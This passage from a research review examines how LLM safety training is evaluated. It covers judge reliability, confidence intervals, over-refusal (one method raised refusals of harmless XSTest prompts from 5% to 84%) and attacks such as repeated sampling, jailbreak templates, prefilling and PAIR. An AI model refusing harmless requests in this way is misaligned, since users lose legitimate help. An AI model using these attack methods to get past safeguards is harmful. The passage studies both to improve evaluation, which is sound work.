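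GPT-4o's scores are probably closer to the truth than the keyword rate. After training on its own responses, Mistral-7B-v0.3 had an average score of 1.3, so at least 79 of its 100 answers must have received the lowest score. Most of the 68 answers without a stock phrase must therefore have been harmless. One refusal in the paper calls the request inappropriate and continues with "We cannot provide any assistance", which a search for "I cannot" would miss.

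But a score of 5 doesn't always mean an answer is dangerous. One model was asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. It described what such a script would do, said it was in "an unspecified programming language", and wrote no code. GPT-4o gave this answer a 5. An answer with a score of 4, however, counts as safe. This strict cut-off doesn't explain the result for the models' own responses, because they also had the lowest average score for all six models.

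### How much 100 prompts can show

Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate of 10% after training on its own responses and 22% after training on the human-labelled pairs. With 100 requests per model, the standard error of the 12-point gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{100}+\frac{0.22\times0.78}{100}} \approx 0.051$$

or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 points, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. For Mistral's 3% and 5%, the standard error is 2.8 points, larger than the gap itself.

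This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models received the same requests. If all ten requests that got past the safer model also got past the other, the standard error of the 12-point gap would be only 3.2 points. Readers can account for this overlap only if researchers publish both models' results for each request.

The human-labelled pairs did worse than each model's own responses for all six models, which is stronger evidence than one comparison would be. But all six tests used the same requests, the first 100 in AdvBench, so an unusual feature of those requests could affect every result. The standard error also leaves out variation between training runs, which can produce different models from the same data.

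### Over-refusal and partial refusal

Like *TIS-DPO*, *More is Less* did not test for over-refusal, so some of its safety gains could come from models that refuse too much. *ThinkSafe* includes an extreme case with DirectRefusal, a method that trains a reasoning model to refuse without thinking the request through. DirectRefusal lowered Qwen3-0.6B's rate of harmful answers on StrongReject, a set of forbidden requests, from 66% to 12%, but raised its refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests from 5% to 84%. The trained model still gave harmful answers to 44% of requests in HarmBench, another test set, so it had probably learned to react to alarming words more than to harm.

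Deng and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 250 safe and 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, using GPT-4o to sort the answers into full refusals, partial refusals and full compliance. They report that their method made the model refuse more unsafe requests. Sampling several answers and returning the one with the highest safety score led to many more partial refusals. So did training with the same label confidence for every pair instead of adjusting it, as the full method does. Deng and colleagues suggest that fixed confidence adds noise to the preferences and makes the model's behavior ambiguous. But they show the results only in a chart, without percentages, and don't discuss how often the model refused safe requests.

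XSTest may also miss many needless refusals. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also measured refusals on WildBenign, a set of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkSafe refused 1.3% of the safe XSTest prompts but 14.9% of the WildBenign ones.

### Scoring fixed responses or generated ones

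Some tests don't ask the model to write anything. They show it existing responses and check whether it prefers the right one. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that such tests cannot in general identify the risk of what a model generates. The argument compares two averages. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of prompts, $q$ the source of the fixed responses, and $\ell(x,y)$ the harm of response $y$ to prompt $x$, on a scale from 0 to $L$:

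$$R_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)], \qquad R_{\text{disc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)]$$

The first is the average harm of the model's own responses, and the second is the average harm of the responses in the dataset. The policy $\pi_\theta$ doesn't appear in the second formula, so its value is the same for every model. A test of which fixed response a model prefers does depend on the model, but it can still miss responses that the dataset lacks, as in this example with a single dangerous request:

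| Response | Dataset | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 99% | 49.5% |
| Open instructions | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Instructions disguised as a story | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Both models are 99 times as likely to refuse as to give open instructions, so a test that compares those two responses gives both models the same score. But Model A gives harmful answers 1% of the time, and Model B gives them 50.5% of the time.

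The gap between the two averages is at most $L$ times the total variation distance between the policy and the source of the fixed responses. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy and the source assign to any set of responses. Razeghi's bound has an extra factor of 2, which isn't needed when harm ranges from 0 to $L$. Two models rarely write the same long response, so the distance is usually close to 1 and the bound allows almost any gap. The bound therefore shows that a test on fixed responses can be badly wrong, but not how wrong a particular test is.

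Attack success rates don't have this problem because the model writes its own answers. The argument applies mainly to accuracy on held-out preference pairs. Tang et al. and He et al. had already found that this accuracy poorly predicts what a model writes.

### Repeated and adaptive attacks

In most of the safety tests, the model gets each question once, but a real attacker can try again. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. If $p$ is 1%, that chance reaches 98% after 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B-Chat each of 160 plain requests 50 times at a very high sampling temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. However, some of the requests were harmless, including one about how adult content creators manage their online presence.

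Fu and colleagues compared ThinkSafe, an offline method, with OPSA, their own version of on-policy self-distillation. They tested Qwen3-8B on 159 harmful behaviours, using jailbreak templates written by people. After ThinkSafe training, only 1.4% of attempts succeeded, but at least one template worked for 90.6% of the behaviours. After OPSA training, the rates were 0.7% and 61.6%.

They also tested two other kinds of attack. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request, guided by the target's replies and a judge's scores. Each cell in the table gives the rate for ThinkSafe first, then for OPSA.

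| Model | Harmful answers to fixed prompts | Prefilling | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% / 15.4% | 5.7% / 2.3% | 25.8% / 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% / 3.9% | 3.8% / 0% | 22.0% / 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% / 1.9% | 0.2% / 0% | 8.6% / 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% / 32.3% | 14.3% / 3.6% | 34.8% / 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 10.0% / 8.8% | 8.2% / 0.4% | 18.0% / 20.5% |

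Fresh sampling helped against prefilling on every model, but PAIR succeeded more often against OPSA than against the other method on three of the five models. A model that does better on fixed prompts can therefore do worse against an attacker who adapts. The two methods also use different losses, so the fresh responses may not explain all of the differences.

### Larger models, longer conversations and agents

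OPSA had little or no advantage on fixed prompts for the two 8-billion-parameter models. Fresh sampling may matter less as models grow, but five small models are too few to establish a trend. Wang and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Deng and colleagues used models with up to 13 billion.

In one test, training on a model's own older answers worked about as well as training on fresh ones. Lee and colleagues compared offline and online training on Qwen3-0.6B, a reasoning model. They averaged three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate into one score, so lower is better. ThinkSafe, the offline method, scored 29.7%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO and 28.9% for on-policy self-distillation, which are both online. ThinkSafe took about 3 hours, including the time to generate its data, compared with about 21 for GRPO and 37 for self-distillation. A version of ThinkSafe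 with an extra penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests scored 26.4% and took about 3.5 hours.

Fu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for fresh sampling, but scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable. Before any safety training, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 68% of HarmBench requests in one paper and 83% in the other. Lee and colleagues sampled each answer at random, whereas Fu and colleagues always took the most likely next token. After ThinkSafe training, the rates were 40% and 8%, respectively. Fu and colleagues updated all the model's weights, while Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added ones.

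Lee and colleagues leave larger models, multi-turn conversations and agents to future work. In a long conversation, an attacker can build on the model's earlier answers, which single-question tests can't detect. An agent can cause harm through actions such as deleting files or sending private data, even if its final message looks harmless. Liu and colleagues also tested EOPSA on reasoning models, but reasoning at length before answering is different from acting over many steps.

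### What the theorems guarantee

Many of the proofs about these methods concern how close training gets to a target policy. For DPO and RLHF, the target is the best policy under a given reward and KL penalty, so its safety depends on the reward. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time and refuses otherwise, the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, and a faulty reward model scores harmful answers 0.2 points above refusals. The target policy then gives harmful answers 45% of the time, so a method guaranteed to reach it will make the model less safe.

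Lee and colleagues prove a result about filtered data. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the starting model, $a$ the share of its responses to a prompt that the filter accepts, and $p^+_{\text{ref}}$ the distribution that remains after removing the rejected ones. For any distribution $r$ that contains only accepted responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = -\log a + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+_{\text{ref}})$$

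The second term is zero only when $r$ equals $p^+_{\text{ref}}$, so the model's own accepted responses are the closest target to the starting model. The result also implies that if the filter accepts 98% of the model's answers to harmless requests, average accuracy on those requests under the target differs from the starting model's by at most two percentage points.

But a response that the filter accepts may still be harmful. If half of a model's responses to dangerous requests are harmful and the filter misses 40% of those, then out of every 100 responses, 20 harmful ones and 50 safe ones pass. The closest target is therefore harmful 29% of the time. ThinkSafe reduces this problem by instructing the model to refuse dangerous requests while it generates the training answers, but the proof sets no limit on how many harmful answers remain.

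Closeness to the target policy limits a trained model's rate of harmful answers only if the target's own rate is known. If the total variation distance between the two is $\delta$, the trained model's harmful rate is at most the target's rate plus $\delta$. A standard inequality gives $\delta \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a KL divergence of 0.02 allows up to ten extra percentage points of harmful answers. Guaranteeing an increase of at most one in a thousand would take a KL divergence of 0.000002 or less. The proof for SafeDPO limits the share of unsafe responses directly, but only for the ideal policy and with correct safety labels.

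Tests can also put an upper limit on how often a model gives harmful answers. If it gives none in $n$ independent trials, its true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Prefilling failed on all 159 behaviours for Qwen3-8B trained with OPSA, so it would probably work on fewer than 1.9% of similar behaviours, provided that the judge missed no harmful answers. To show in the same way that a model's rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 responses with no harmful ones.
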